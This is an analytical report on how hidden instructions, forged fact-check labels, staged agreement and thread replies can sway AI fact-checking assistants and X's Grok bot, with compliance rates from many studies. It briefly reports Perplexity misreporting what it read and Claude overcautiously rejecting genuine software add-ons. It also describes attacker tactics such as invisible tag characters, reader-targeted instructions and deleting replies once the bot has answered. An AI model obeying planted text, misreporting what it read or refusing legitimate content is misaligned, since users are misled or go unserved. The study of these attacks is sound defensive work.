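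One template in this group comes close to an attack on a fact-checker. It declares a page the authoritative source on its topic and tells the model to trust no other. It appeared on 540 pages, all on one site. If the dam company used it, an assistant that obeyed would ignore the regulator's list, even though the page never told it to answer "false". None of the study's categories consists of instructions to rate a particular claim true or false.

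Planted text is far more common where the author has something to gain and expects an AI system to read it. Search Engine Journal reports that Mohan Zhang and co-authors examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text aimed at AI screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these cases contained only blocks of keywords, with no explicit instruction. Explicit instructions might therefore appear in up to about one résumé in 1,000, which would be roughly 100 times the rate that Khodayari and Acharya found for web pages.

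Researchers whose papers were under review had a similar motive. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden requests for favourable reviews in preprints by authors from 14 institutions, and Zhicheng Lin later counted 18 affected manuscripts. Some authors said they were trying to catch reviewers who secretly used AI. Lin rejected this explanation because catching those reviewers would not require asking for praise. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, now classifies hidden instructions to models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

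In July 2026, a man suing a medical group in Connecticut filed a motion that contained an instruction in tiny white text for any AI system processing it to agree with the filing. The judge was reading the case on paper and noticed that two of the filings had more white space than the others. He sanctioned the man and wrote that the attempt was improper even though it had failed.

Pages about disputed claims probably resemble résumés and lawsuits more than they do the average web page, so one in 124,000 is likely too low for the pages a fact-checking assistant reads, though these figures don't show by how much.

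### How many of the instructions would reach a model

Many planted instructions are in places that text extraction usually drops, so they usually don't reach an assistant's model. Of the 15,387 that Khodayari and Acharya confirmed, 7,887 were in response headers, 1,996 in structured data and 675 in code comments. Only 4,608, or 30%, were in ordinary page elements, where an extractor would normally pick them up.

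Nearly all of the planted instructions were invisible to people. About 70% were in parts of the page or response that browsers never display. In January 2026, the researchers opened the pages where the instruction was in an ordinary page element, and they could see it in only 236 of the 4,608 cases. In another 1,583, the instruction had disappeared, sometimes because a job advert had closed or a form had changed.

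An assistant encounters a planted instruction only if its search returns the page containing it. Planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and were concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million in popularity. An assistant that relies on national newspapers would rarely encounter one. It might encounter more when checking an obscure claim, because a small local site may have the only relevant page.

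The scans counted archived pages and didn't track what assistants retrieved for real questions, so they don't measure how often assistants encounter planted instructions. A bot summoned to answer a question about a post that contains an instruction always encounters it, however rare such posts are elsewhere on X.

### How often models obeyed instructions found on real pages

Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether models would follow the instructions they had found. They chose 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one, in each of the four forms described earlier. They then read all 5,200 results to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead.

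The models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate depended heavily on the form of the page:

| Form of the page | Compliance rate | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models obeyed planted instructions most often, at 8.0% of the time when they received extracted text. The medium, large and closed-source groups obeyed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time on the same text. Across all four forms, closed-source models obeyed in five of 800 trials.

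The difference is probably due in part to extraction, which, as noted earlier, removes the signs that somebody hid the text. Failed trials explain little of the difference on average. Leaving them out raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below 3.9%. But small models were the most obedient and also the most likely to fail on long pages, so the HTML figure may leave out some cases in which they would have obeyed.

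Part of the difference is probably also due to models not receiving some of the instructions. A snapshot of the page as a browser displays it omits most hidden elements. Extraction removes anything in a response header, but the researchers still ran every instruction in all four forms. Compliance with instructions in extracted text may therefore have been higher than 3.9% among models that received them.

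Closed-source models pointed out the planted instructions in 25.1% of trials, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it, for example by switching to German, so a warning in an answer doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is sound.

These low rates, like the one for hidden commands in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, are encouraging but may not last. Most of the instructions were fixed strings requesting something unrelated to the page, and Khodayari and Acharya suggest that better-tailored ones could succeed more often. The attacks by Gong and colleagues succeeded far more often when the goal was a wrong answer to the user's own question, which is what the dam company wants.

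### Tests in which the model gives a judgement

Assessing a product is closer to fact-checking than summarising is, because the model has to weigh what it reads and reach a conclusion. The Guardian ran an early test of this kind in December 2024, soon after OpenAI added search to ChatGPT. Its journalists built a fake page of camera reviews and asked ChatGPT about the camera. When the page contained a hidden instruction to rate the camera favourably, ChatGPT did so despite the page's negative reviews, according to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*.

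Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* reports that hidden text could also sway the answer even when it contained no instructions. The Guardian believed this was the first demonstration of such an attack on a live AI search product, according to The Star's *ChatGPT search is vulnerable, can easily mislead users*. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible but gave no compliance rate, and OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since.

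A newer test, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, took a similar approach with consumer assistants. The trade site invented a pair of earbuds and published a separate fake review page for each assistant. On 10 and 11 June 2026, its staff pasted each link into the matching assistant's chat window and asked what a buyer should know.

A block of text outside the visible area contained instructions for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and end their reply with a tag. Each page had its own tag, so an assistant could only have got that tag from the hidden text. The site's server log separately recorded which assistants had opened their page. The test could therefore distinguish an assistant that resisted the instruction from one that never read it.

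Nine of the twelve assistants opened the page. ChatGPT did not, and said so. Copilot and Meta AI didn't open it either but answered anyway, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name. Perplexity opened its page twice and claimed both times that it could not, although its suggested follow-up questions repeated details from the page. An assistant's own account of what it read is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it was exposed to a page's contents.

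Only Mistral's assistant obeyed. It gave a fair summary, including the complaints about the battery, and then added a note with the false praise and the tag. The equivalent in a fact-check would be an answer that correctly reports the failed inspection and then adds the dam company's assurance that the dam is safe. Claude, Grok and Kimi pointed out the hidden instruction, and Claude and Kimi also warned the user not to trust the page.

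Three of the twelve assistants had no instruction to obey, so the compliance rate here is one in nine. That figure is very rough. If the nine were a random sample of assistants, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 48%. Each assistant had one run, except Perplexity, which had two, and the instruction was deliberately obvious. The site also publishes for marketers, who may want to know whether the trick works.

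The same page carried a planted false claim, visible and anonymous, that the battery stopped holding a charge after about three months. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated the claim, four as fact and four with a warning that it was unverified. The false claim was thus more effective than the instruction, as in the poisoning experiments on fact-checkers. But the user had asked what the page said, and the product was invented, so there was no other source. Repeating the claim was therefore partly what the question called for.

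### Very high rates in peer review

Tests on scientific papers have produced far higher compliance rates. For *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in papers that had been submitted to two machine learning conferences before November 2022, then asked ChatGPT and Gemini to review them. In 5,600 experiments, ChatGPT followed the instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones.

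A larger version of the study appeared in the journal *Scientometrics* in July 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that this version used 100 papers, placed the instructions in three positions and collected 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems.

Acceptance rates for papers with hidden instructions need to be compared with the rates for the same papers without them. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used LLMs to generate about 1,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Simple hidden instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without them. An attack on one of those models could get nearly every paper accepted while changing fewer than one recommendation in 20.

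Torrielli and colleagues also tested instructions that don't have this problem. Some told the chatbot to refuse to review the paper, and others told it to send the reviewer to an outside web address. A chatbot would seldom do either unprompted, yet both instructions worked more than 98% of the time, according to Search Engine Journal. Instructions to mark the review by swapping in lookalike Cyrillic letters worked 94% of the time on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini. The chatbots were therefore following the planted instructions, even if it is uncertain how many recommendations changed.

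*Verdict integrity* requires this kind of comparison for every claim, and one study of medical peer review came close to it. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* first recorded whether each of four models would accept or reject a manuscript, then hid text in the manuscript pushing for the opposite decision. An acceptance therefore couldn't count as a success for the hidden text if the model had already accepted the manuscript without it. But each model saw each version only once, so the design can't separate the effect of the hidden text from ordinary variation between runs.

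Hidden text can also affect the reasoning behind a judgement. *Invisible Text Injection* reports that hidden text made models significantly worse at finding scientific flaws. The test used four versions of a urology paper, one sound and three with a flaw, each in a different section. The published version, *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, lists the models as Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. All three were small and inexpensive, and newer models have long since replaced them. A fact-checker with the same weakness might overlook the regulator's list as well as return the wrong label.

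Conference organisers now use the same technique against reviewers. NeurIPS, which bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, hid text in its 2026 submissions instructing models to include telltale phrases in their reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes the method as effective. Each reviewer caught this way used a model that obeyed planted text outside the laboratory. But the organisers can't calculate a compliance rate, because they can't count the reviewers whose chatbots ignored the instruction.

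Even in peer review, hidden requests for praise have sometimes failed to raise an AI reviewer's scores, and have lowered them when the model detected the request.

### Which rates apply to a fact-check

Measured compliance therefore ranges from 0.2% to more than 98%, and much of the difference comes from the tasks the researchers set. In the peer-review tests, the user gave the model a single document, so the model almost certainly read the hidden text, and no other source contradicted it. The hidden instructions were to change a review the model was already writing. On the web pages, the instruction often never reached the model and was typically unrelated to writing a summary.

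The Northmere check falls between the two. In its planted sentence, the dam company asks for a particular verdict. The assistant's task is to give a verdict, so the request fits the task as well as a hidden request for a good review does. But the assistant also has the regulator's list and the newspaper article, which both contradict the verdict the company wants.

The poisoning experiments come closest to this situation, because the models had to judge a claim with genuine evidence available. In those tests, plain instructions reversed 5% to 21% of the verdicts of OpenAI's models and up to half of Llama 3.3 70B's. Current assistants may resist better than these older models, but an attacker can try many wordings.

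The choice of rate matters a lot in the earlier example, where 500 people ask a bot about the dam company's post. At 0.6%, the average for closed-source models on real web pages, three people would get the company's verdict. At 13.9%, the lowest rate in the tests by He and colleagues, about 70 would.

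## Forged fact-check labels and false claims of authority

The dam company can try to sway the assistant without giving it an order, by making its press page look credible. For example, it can place a badge reading "Fact-checked: FALSE" beside the inspection claim. This is forged authority, meaning false signs of credibility that are meant to make a model trust a source. Unlike an ordinary planted falsehood about the dam, forged authority concerns who made a statement, who checked it, or how many others agree with it.

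### Forms of forged authority

| Form | What the dam company might publish | Instruction or falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared authority | A note calling its page the only official record and telling AI systems to trust no other | Both |
| Fake label or rating | A "Fact-checked: FALSE" badge | Falsehood |
| Invented institution | A report from a made-up "Institute for Reservoir Safety" | Falsehood |
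| Staged agreement | A report, a news story and a forum thread, apparently by different people, which all state that the dam passed | Falsehood |
| Citation chain | The made-up institute's report, a news story that cites it, and a forum thread that cites both | Falsehood |

The note in the first row combines a false statement (this is the only official record) with a command (trust no other). Any of the other forms would also combine the two if a command were added. In staged agreement, the most important falsehood may be the unstated one that the pages are independent, which readers assume when they see three pages by different people.

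At least one website already declares its own pages authoritative. Khodayari and Acharya found the same template on 540 of them, labeling each page "the authoritative source of information" on its topic. The template also includes a request for the page to be cited and given "proper exposure" in all discussions, so the template's author may have wanted publicity more than a particular verdict.

### How fact-checkers label their work for machines

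Professional fact-checkers publish labels that software can read. They use ClaimReview, a format that the Duke Reporters' Lab developed with Google, Google's Jigsaw unit and Schema.org, according to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026). A fact-checker adds a short block of code to an article, giving the claim, who made it, who checked it and the rating. Visitors don't see the block. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* gives the example of a page that rates the claim "The world is flat" 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 and labels it "False".

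Search engines and social networks used these labels to find and display fact-checks. Fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles by July 2025, and Google estimated in 2019 that the labels probably appeared in its search results about 4 billion times a year, according to Poynter (2025).

Google no longer displays ClaimReview labels in search results. In June 2025, it announced that it was phasing them out, along with six other kinds of structured data, because people didn't use them much (Google, 2025). Full Fact objected in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that the change would make reliable information harder to find. Other services can still read the labels, and Poynter reports that some fact-checkers now use them to give chatbots cues. If assistants come to rely on these cues, attackers will have more reason to forge them.

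### Who can write a label, and what search services verify

Data Commons' *Fact Checks* describes ClaimReview as an open standard, so anyone who controls a web page can add a label to it. People can also add labels through Google's software interface, the *Fact Check Tools API*, if they have authorised access to the site in Search Console, Google's service for site owners. This rule prevents the dam company from labelling the newspaper's article, but the company can still label its own press page.

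Google set conditions for displaying a label in search results. A site needed several labelled pages and a corrections policy, and it had to attribute each claim to a source outside the site. The label had to match the article, and the link in the label had to lead to the same site. Fact-checkers also had to cite primary sources and explain their methods. Google excluded the websites of political parties, campaigns and elected officials. An algorithm decided which labels to show.

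None of these conditions required anyone to confirm that a verdict was right. A company willing to publish a series of "fact-checks" about its critics could have met most of them, although Google also had general standards for accountability and against misrepresentation. Even these safeguards don't apply when an assistant reads a label directly from a page's code. The fact-checker's name in the label is plain text, so the dam company could enter any name.

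Honest publishers have also made mistakes in their labels. A blog post from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes how The Washington Post read the rating scale backwards. Its article judged claims by Tom Price, then US health secretary, to be very false, but its label rated them 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, which means mostly true under the ClaimReview standard. Software that relied on the label would have got the opposite of the newspaper's verdict.

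An assistant can also get labels from a database. Google's Claim Search API, for example, returns the same fact-checks as its public search tool, Fact Check Explorer. Being in such a database doesn't prove a publisher is reputable. For *VERITAS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) collected about 398,000 labelled reviews from 848 publishers, mostly to build a test for fact-checking systems. They discarded about 64,000 (16%) because the publisher didn't belong to either of two professional networks, the International Fact-Checking Network and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. The discarded reviews weren't necessarily forged, since an honest fact-checker may belong to neither network.

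A forged "false" label on the inspection claim would look normal among genuine labels. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are wrong, and of the 214,646 labelled claims analysed in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, they had rated 76.3% false or misleading and only 4.3% true.

For now, a visible badge would probably reach more assistants than a forged ClaimReview label, because text extractors usually drop structured data and keep the words on the page.

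### Documented forgeries

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a forged ClaimReview label. That is weak evidence that none exist, because visitors can't see the labels and few people have a reason to inspect them. Khodayari and Acharya found planted text in structured data, but they searched for phrases typical of instructions, which a forged label needn't contain.

People have impersonated fact-checkers in other ways. Before the 2016 US election, the hoaxer Paul Horner set up a fake web address for the fact-checking site Snopes to draw readers to his invented stories, according to Poynter (2018). Partisan and state-sponsored groups have also called themselves fact-checkers. These efforts targeted people, but an assistant that searches the web could retrieve the same pages.

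The closest documented case aimed at AI systems is a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the press covered in July 2026, describes how the copy used DeBank's name with a different ending to the web address. The fake site's structured data presented it as the DeBank app and falsely named DeBank's real domain as the publisher. The dam company could likewise falsely name a respected fact-checker as the author of a ClaimReview label.

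The fake site also contained hidden text that told AI systems to ignore their previous instructions and rank the site first for searches such as "Is DeBank safe?" The text called the site the "verified, authoritative destination" for DeBank. It also listed invented credentials, including a user trust score of 9.9 out of 10 and "official" infrastructure, as SC Media reports. Another line told the model not to mention the word "Auction", because the fake address ended in that word, which was the easiest way for a user to spot the fraud.

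Zscaler, a security company, gave the content of the fake site to an AI agent and asked it which addresses were trustworthy for DeBank. It ran the agent on 26 models in three situations:

| What the agent received | Models that called the fake site legitimate |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the genuine one | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, but not the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

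Only two of the 26 models failed, and only when they had no genuine site for comparison. It's odd that GPT-5.4 failed when it had other sources but not when it had the fake site alone. Zscaler doesn't report how often it repeated each test, so chance may explain this. The question asked the models to identify trustworthy sites, which may also have made them more cautious. Someone who just wanted to log in to DeBank probably wouldn't word a question that way.

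The test doesn't show which of the command, the false credentials and the structured data misled the two models. Zscaler suggests that some agents give structured data more weight than ordinary page text, but it didn't compare their effects.

A separate campaign described in the same report used forged software documentation to try to persuade AI agents to buy a worthless licence key, and four of the 26 models paid. One of the attacker's ten linked GitHub projects was named "llm-fact-check-protocol", so the attacker may have been targeting people who build AI fact-checkers.

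### How often forged authority changed an answer

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026) compared several forms of forged authority in a controlled test called SearchGEO. The name refers to generative engine optimisation, which means writing web pages so that AI systems will feature them in their answers. The researchers asked 13 models the same 44 questions as in their hidden-text test, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes.

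Each model could search any number of times before answering. Its first search returned up to ten stored Google results, but the researchers had replaced either the top result or the top three with planted pages. Later searches for something quite different returned live results with no planted pages.

The planted pages promoted an invented product or service, such as a supplement called GlucoBalance Pro. The researchers planted them in three arrangements:

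- For forged authority, they planted one page with false credentials, such as a systematic review in an invented journal.
- For staged agreement, they planted three pages of different kinds, such as an institution's briefing, a news article and a forum thread. All three backed the product without mentioning one another.
- For the citation chain, they planted a finding from an apparent authority, a review that cited it, and a forum thread that cited both.

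An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the product, even with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". The table gives the success rates. The overall rate also covers attacks that used hidden instructions, hidden false facts and misleading search snippets.

| Model | Overall | Forged authority | Staged agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
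| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
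| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **13.4%** | **14.2%** | **24.8%** | **37.2%** |

All three arrangements worked far more often than the hidden instructions (0.3%) and hidden false facts (2.4%) described earlier. No model recommended any of the invented products in 572 runs without the planted pages, so the pages were clearly the cause.

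Small differences in the table mean little. Each model answered 44 questions per arrangement, so one question changes a rate by 2.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates for staged agreement and the citation chain differ by one question.

The citation chain's success also varied by subject. Across all the models, it succeeded on 65.7% of questions about consumer technology, 42.0% of those about law, 23.1% of those about health and 18.2% of those about finance. Schlichtkrull's models were also most suspicious of texts about health and finance. A dam inspection falls into none of these areas, so it's hard to say how suspicious a model would be of a text about one.

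Staged agreement had a higher average success rate than forged authority, but it used three planted pages instead of one, so the number of pages alone could have explained the difference. The researchers tested this on Gemini 3 Flash. One page from the staged set succeeded 39% of the time, two succeeded 55% and three succeeded 77%. Repeating a single forged-authority page two or three times made almost no difference. Moving the three staged pages down the results also had no clear effect, with success rates of 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. So against this model, the dam company would gain more from three different-looking pages than from three copies of its press page.

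Some attacks that failed still influenced the answer. The researchers had another model score each answer from 0 (matching a reference answer) to 1 (fully adopting the attacker's position), and compared the scores with and without the planted pages. In 15.0% of the failed citation chains, the planted pages raised the score by at least 0.3. A fact-checking assistant might similarly give the right verdict on Northmere but add doubts from the made-up institute.

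Asking a model to review its own answer might not reveal that an attack has succeeded. On the technology questions, the researchers asked models to rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. After successful attacks, the models gave an average rating of 0.61, while a separate model that didn't know about the attacks gave 0.30.

The software around a model also changed its vulnerability. When Gemini 3 Flash ran inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, the success rate of a single forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same software lowered the rate from 22.7% to 11.4%. Testing a model on its own may therefore not show how vulnerable a product built on it will be. Renault and colleagues likewise found that Grok's public bot did worse than the models behind it. The researchers who tested OpenClaw also tried a prompt that warned models about doubtful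 sources, which helped but didn't stop the attacks.

### What these rates mean for fact-checking

The models in SearchGEO were recommending products and services, not checking claims. The bar for success was fairly low because even a hedged recommendation counted, while an attack on a fact-check usually has to reverse a verdict. The genuine search results also didn't mention the invented products, so no source directly contradicted the planted pages. At Northmere, the regulator's list would contradict the planted pages once the regulator updated it.

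Other features of the test could make the rates too low for some fact-checks. A model that had never heard of GlucoBalance Pro could recommend a well-known treatment instead, but a model checking a new claim about an obscure dam has no familiar answer to give. The researchers also didn't let their planted pages impersonate real institutions, which a real attacker could do. ADMIT, the poisoning attack described earlier, included invented reports attributed to Reuters.

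The rates also apply only when the attacker has already got one or three pages into the top search results, which is easier on topics with little coverage.

The two most resistant models seemed to be resistant for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated, then based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4 mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and the researchers suggest that it relied more on knowledge from its training, which would hardly help at Northmere.

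A smaller experiment in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* shows how much the results depend on the task. The researchers asked the same two models to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw. When three planted pages agreed on an invented skill, GPT-5.4 mini recommended it and gave the command to install it in all ten cases. In the main test, staged agreement had fooled the model on only one question.

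Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the invented skills, but it also rejected too much. With no planted pages, it gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its genuine skills. A fact-checking assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it dismissed a true report about Northmere because it did not recognize the dam or the people reporting on it.

### Why a checker can't ignore authority and agreement

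A checker can refuse to obey commands in the pages it reads and lose almost nothing, because a command is rarely evidence about the claim. Forged authority, however, exploits judgements that a checker is supposed to make. If a checker ignored signs of authority, it would have no reason to believe a regulator over an anonymous forum post, and if it ignored agreement, it would give three independent witnesses no more weight than one.

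Probability theory shows how much depends on whether sources are independent. Suppose a checker is assessing the false claim that the Northmere dam passed its inspection. Its odds after reading *n* independent sources are

odds after = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

where each *r* is how many times more likely that source would be to report a pass if the dam had passed than if it had failed. Language models don't carry out this calculation when they write an answer, but it gives a standard for judging the result.

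Suppose the checker starts with a 20% probability that the dam passed, or odds of 1 to 4, and then finds three pages reporting a pass. How much the probability should change depends on where the pages came from, even if their wording is identical in every case. If the pages are independent and each has an *r* of 3, the odds become 27 to 4, or a probability of about 87%. If two of the pages only repeat the third, the three count as one source with an *r* of 3, and the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the dam company wrote all three and would have published them whatever the inspector found, *r* is 1 and the probability should stay at 20%.

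When several sources agree on a wrong answer, a model can repeat it even if it otherwise answers the question correctly every time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, several other AI agents all gave the same wrong name for a past vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, and the model repeated it. In further tests, accuracy fell as more agents gave the wrong answer. The model was fairly small, and the false agreement came from a simulated conversation rather than web pages, so a large model with a search engine might be less affected.

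Honest news also spreads through citation chains, so treating every chain as suspicious wouldn't solve the problem. If the regulator publishes the failed inspection, the newspaper will cite the regulator and residents on the forum will cite the newspaper. A checker should count the three as roughly one source but still believe them, because the regulator actually inspected the dam.

The difference is where the chain begins, so the checker has to find the original source and confirm it is genuine. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when it had the real one for comparison, which suggests that this check can work well. It would be hardest to carry out at Northmere in the days before the regulator updates its list.

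## Replies and quoted posts read by bots that answer in public

The dam company can also reach a bot on X without a web page. When a resident posts that the Northmere dam has failed its inspection, the company can reply to the post. If someone then asks "@grok is this true?", the bot may read the company's reply along with the claim.

### What a summoned bot may read

The table lists text that could enter a summoned bot's context. A quoted post is one that a user has embedded in their own post, and a link card is the preview X displays for a link.

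| Text | Who writes it | Does Grok's public bot read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The post that tags the bot | The person asking | Yes |
| The post directly above it | The author of the claim, or someone replying to it | Yes |
| Earlier posts in the thread | Anyone who can reply | Yes, according to xAI |
| Replies elsewhere in the thread | Anyone who can reply | Unconfirmed |
| Quoted posts | The author of the quoted post | Probably |
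| Details on a link or video card | The person who posts the card, or the linked site | Yes, at least in September 2025 |
| Alt text | The person who posts the image | Unconfirmed |
| Profile descriptions | The account's owner | Yes, when a user asks about them |
| Posts found by search | Anyone with an account | Probably |

xAI publishes prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot on the code-sharing site GitHub, where its page now has the name SpaceXAI. As of September 2026, it had not updated them since 18 November 2025. The prompts may not show which posts the surrounding software collects for each request.

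More information is public about the Grok chat assistant. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025) reproduces the system prompts that xAI released in May 2025. According to these prompts, the assistant could analyse X profiles, posts and links, read images and PDFs that users uploaded, and search both X and the web.

An unofficial copy of a later chat prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), lists a tool that fetches a post, the posts above it, and its replies. Another tool searches X by meaning and returns ten posts by default.

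If the public bot has the same tools, it could read any reply in the thread, even one that the person asking never saw. xAI doesn't appear to have confirmed this. It is also unclear how many replies the bot reads in a long thread.

The prompts xAI publishes for its bot may not match the ones in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed a fault in the bot partly on a line in its prompt. The programmer Simon Willison reported that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts, and urged xAI to update them automatically instead of by hand.

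### Where people summon Grok, and who sees the answer

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges in which a user tagged Grok in a post and the bot answered. The exchanges came from the feature's first three months, March to May 2025. In 79.8% of them, the user tagged Grok in a reply to an existing post. An AI model classed 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify a claim.

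In *Grok in the Wild* (2026), Mei, Wolfe and colleagues studied 41,735 exchanges with Grok from August to November 2025. More than half of the requests were at least two levels below the thread's first post, and fact-checking was more common deep in threads. At that depth, the post directly above the request is a reply. If a resident tagged Grok under the dam company's reply and asked "is this true?", Grok would have to determine whether "this" meant the company's statement or the original claim.

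Few people see the answers. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median answer had 44 impressions and no likes. Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views after 48 hours, compared with 39,304 for the posts that started the threads. People usually summoned Grok hours after the first post, when most attention had probably passed.

A few answers get far more views, which raises the mean to 147. In the earlier example, 500 people asked about the dam company's post and 40 got a false verdict. At 147 views each, those 40 answers would have about 5,900 views, far fewer than a typical first post gets.

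But Mei and colleagues saw users quote Grok's earlier posts to support their side of an argument, so the dam company could quote a favourable verdict long after people had stopped replying in the thread. Any Community Note usually comes later. In the sample collected by Bobek and colleagues, users had summoned Grok first on 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a note rated helpful.

### Why a thread is easier to attack than a web page

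The dam company has to get its page into the search results to reach an assistant through the web, but in a thread it only has to post a reply. If the bot doesn't read every reply, the company can tag the bot underneath its own reply, putting that reply directly above the request. Since March 2026, tagging the bot would normally require a Premium subscription.

The company can also wait to see which claims spread before it replies. In the 2025 sample, users who wanted something verified summoned Grok a median of 6.03 hours after the original post. A company that replied within an hour or two would have its reply in the thread before most of these requests.

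It would then see the result almost immediately. Bobek and colleagues measured a median response time of 2.68 minutes, and the bot was faster still by early 2026. An attacker who edits a web page may have to wait for search engines to notice the change, but an attacker in a thread can try one wording after another. If each wording has a probability *q* of working, the probability that at least one of *n* wordings works is

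1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 5% and 20 answered attempts, that comes to about 64%. In the data from Mei and colleagues, Grok answered only 62% of the posts that tagged it, so 20 answers would take about 32 requests. The formula assumes each wording has an independent chance, but a model that recognises one planted instruction will probably recognise similar ones, so the real figure could be much lower. Still, the company could run these trials in an unrelated thread and use only the successful wording at Northmere.

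Once the bot has answered, the company can delete its own reply. A resident who later doubted the verdict would find nothing suspicious in the thread. Deletion also makes attacks harder to study. Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of Grok's answers when they looked for them again after 48 hours. Bobek and colleagues had to leave out any exchange with a missing request or answer.

The verdict appears under @grok, the platform's own account. Residents who would distrust a denial from the dam company may accept it from the bot, especially since Grok rarely names its sources.

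### Instructions in strangers' posts

In December 2024, three months before users could tag Grok, the security researcher Rehberger tested whether its chat assistant would follow instructions written by other people. *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* reports that when asked to analyse another user's post, Grok printed the words and emoji specified in the post instead of summarising it. Grok also followed instructions inside an image.

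Rehberger then used invisible tag characters to hide an instruction to answer 42 around the visible question "What is 1+1?", and Grok answered 42. Grok could also read hidden text through xAI's API, so the weakness wasn't confined to the app. The models that Graves tested rarely obeyed such text without help, so invisible characters might work on one company's bot and fail on another's.

Another test produced answers that varied by reader. xAI had started including each user's name, X handle and region in Grok's context. Rehberger made a PDF about Einstein with instructions that applied only to certain readers. Most people who asked for a summary would learn that Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany. When Rehberger asked under his own name, Grok gave the birthplace as Seattle and added that Einstein had said the Earth was flat. It did not follow the file's instructions for Elon Musk or for users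 in Canada.

The dam company could use a condition like this to make the bot mislead people in the Northmere region and give everyone else the correct verdict. A journalist in another country who tested the bot would find nothing wrong. In a public thread, other people could see the false answers, but few would look. It isn't publicly known whether the bot's context includes the name or region of the person asking.

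These demonstrations used an early version of Grok, and the current bot may behave differently. They show that the attacks were possible, but Rehberger doesn't report how often they failed.

Rehberger reported all the problems to xAI, which closed his reports as "Informational". A day or two after he published them, xAI partly fixed a separate flaw that let an attacker extract a user's chat history. He reports no fix for Grok following instructions in posts or PDFs. He recommended that xAI remove tag characters from what the app sends the model.

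### Posts that Grok found by searching

An attacker can also reach Grok from outside the thread. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted an instruction on X together with an invented word. Willison (2025) describes in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* how Grok then answered questions containing the word with a haiku praising an AI product called Glif. Stelzer had written the instruction in stylised characters, which Willison at first mistook for a language such as Thai.

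The attack worked because Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts before every answer. Hardly anyone else had used the invented word, so the search returned Stelzer's post. xAI does not seem to have responded publicly.

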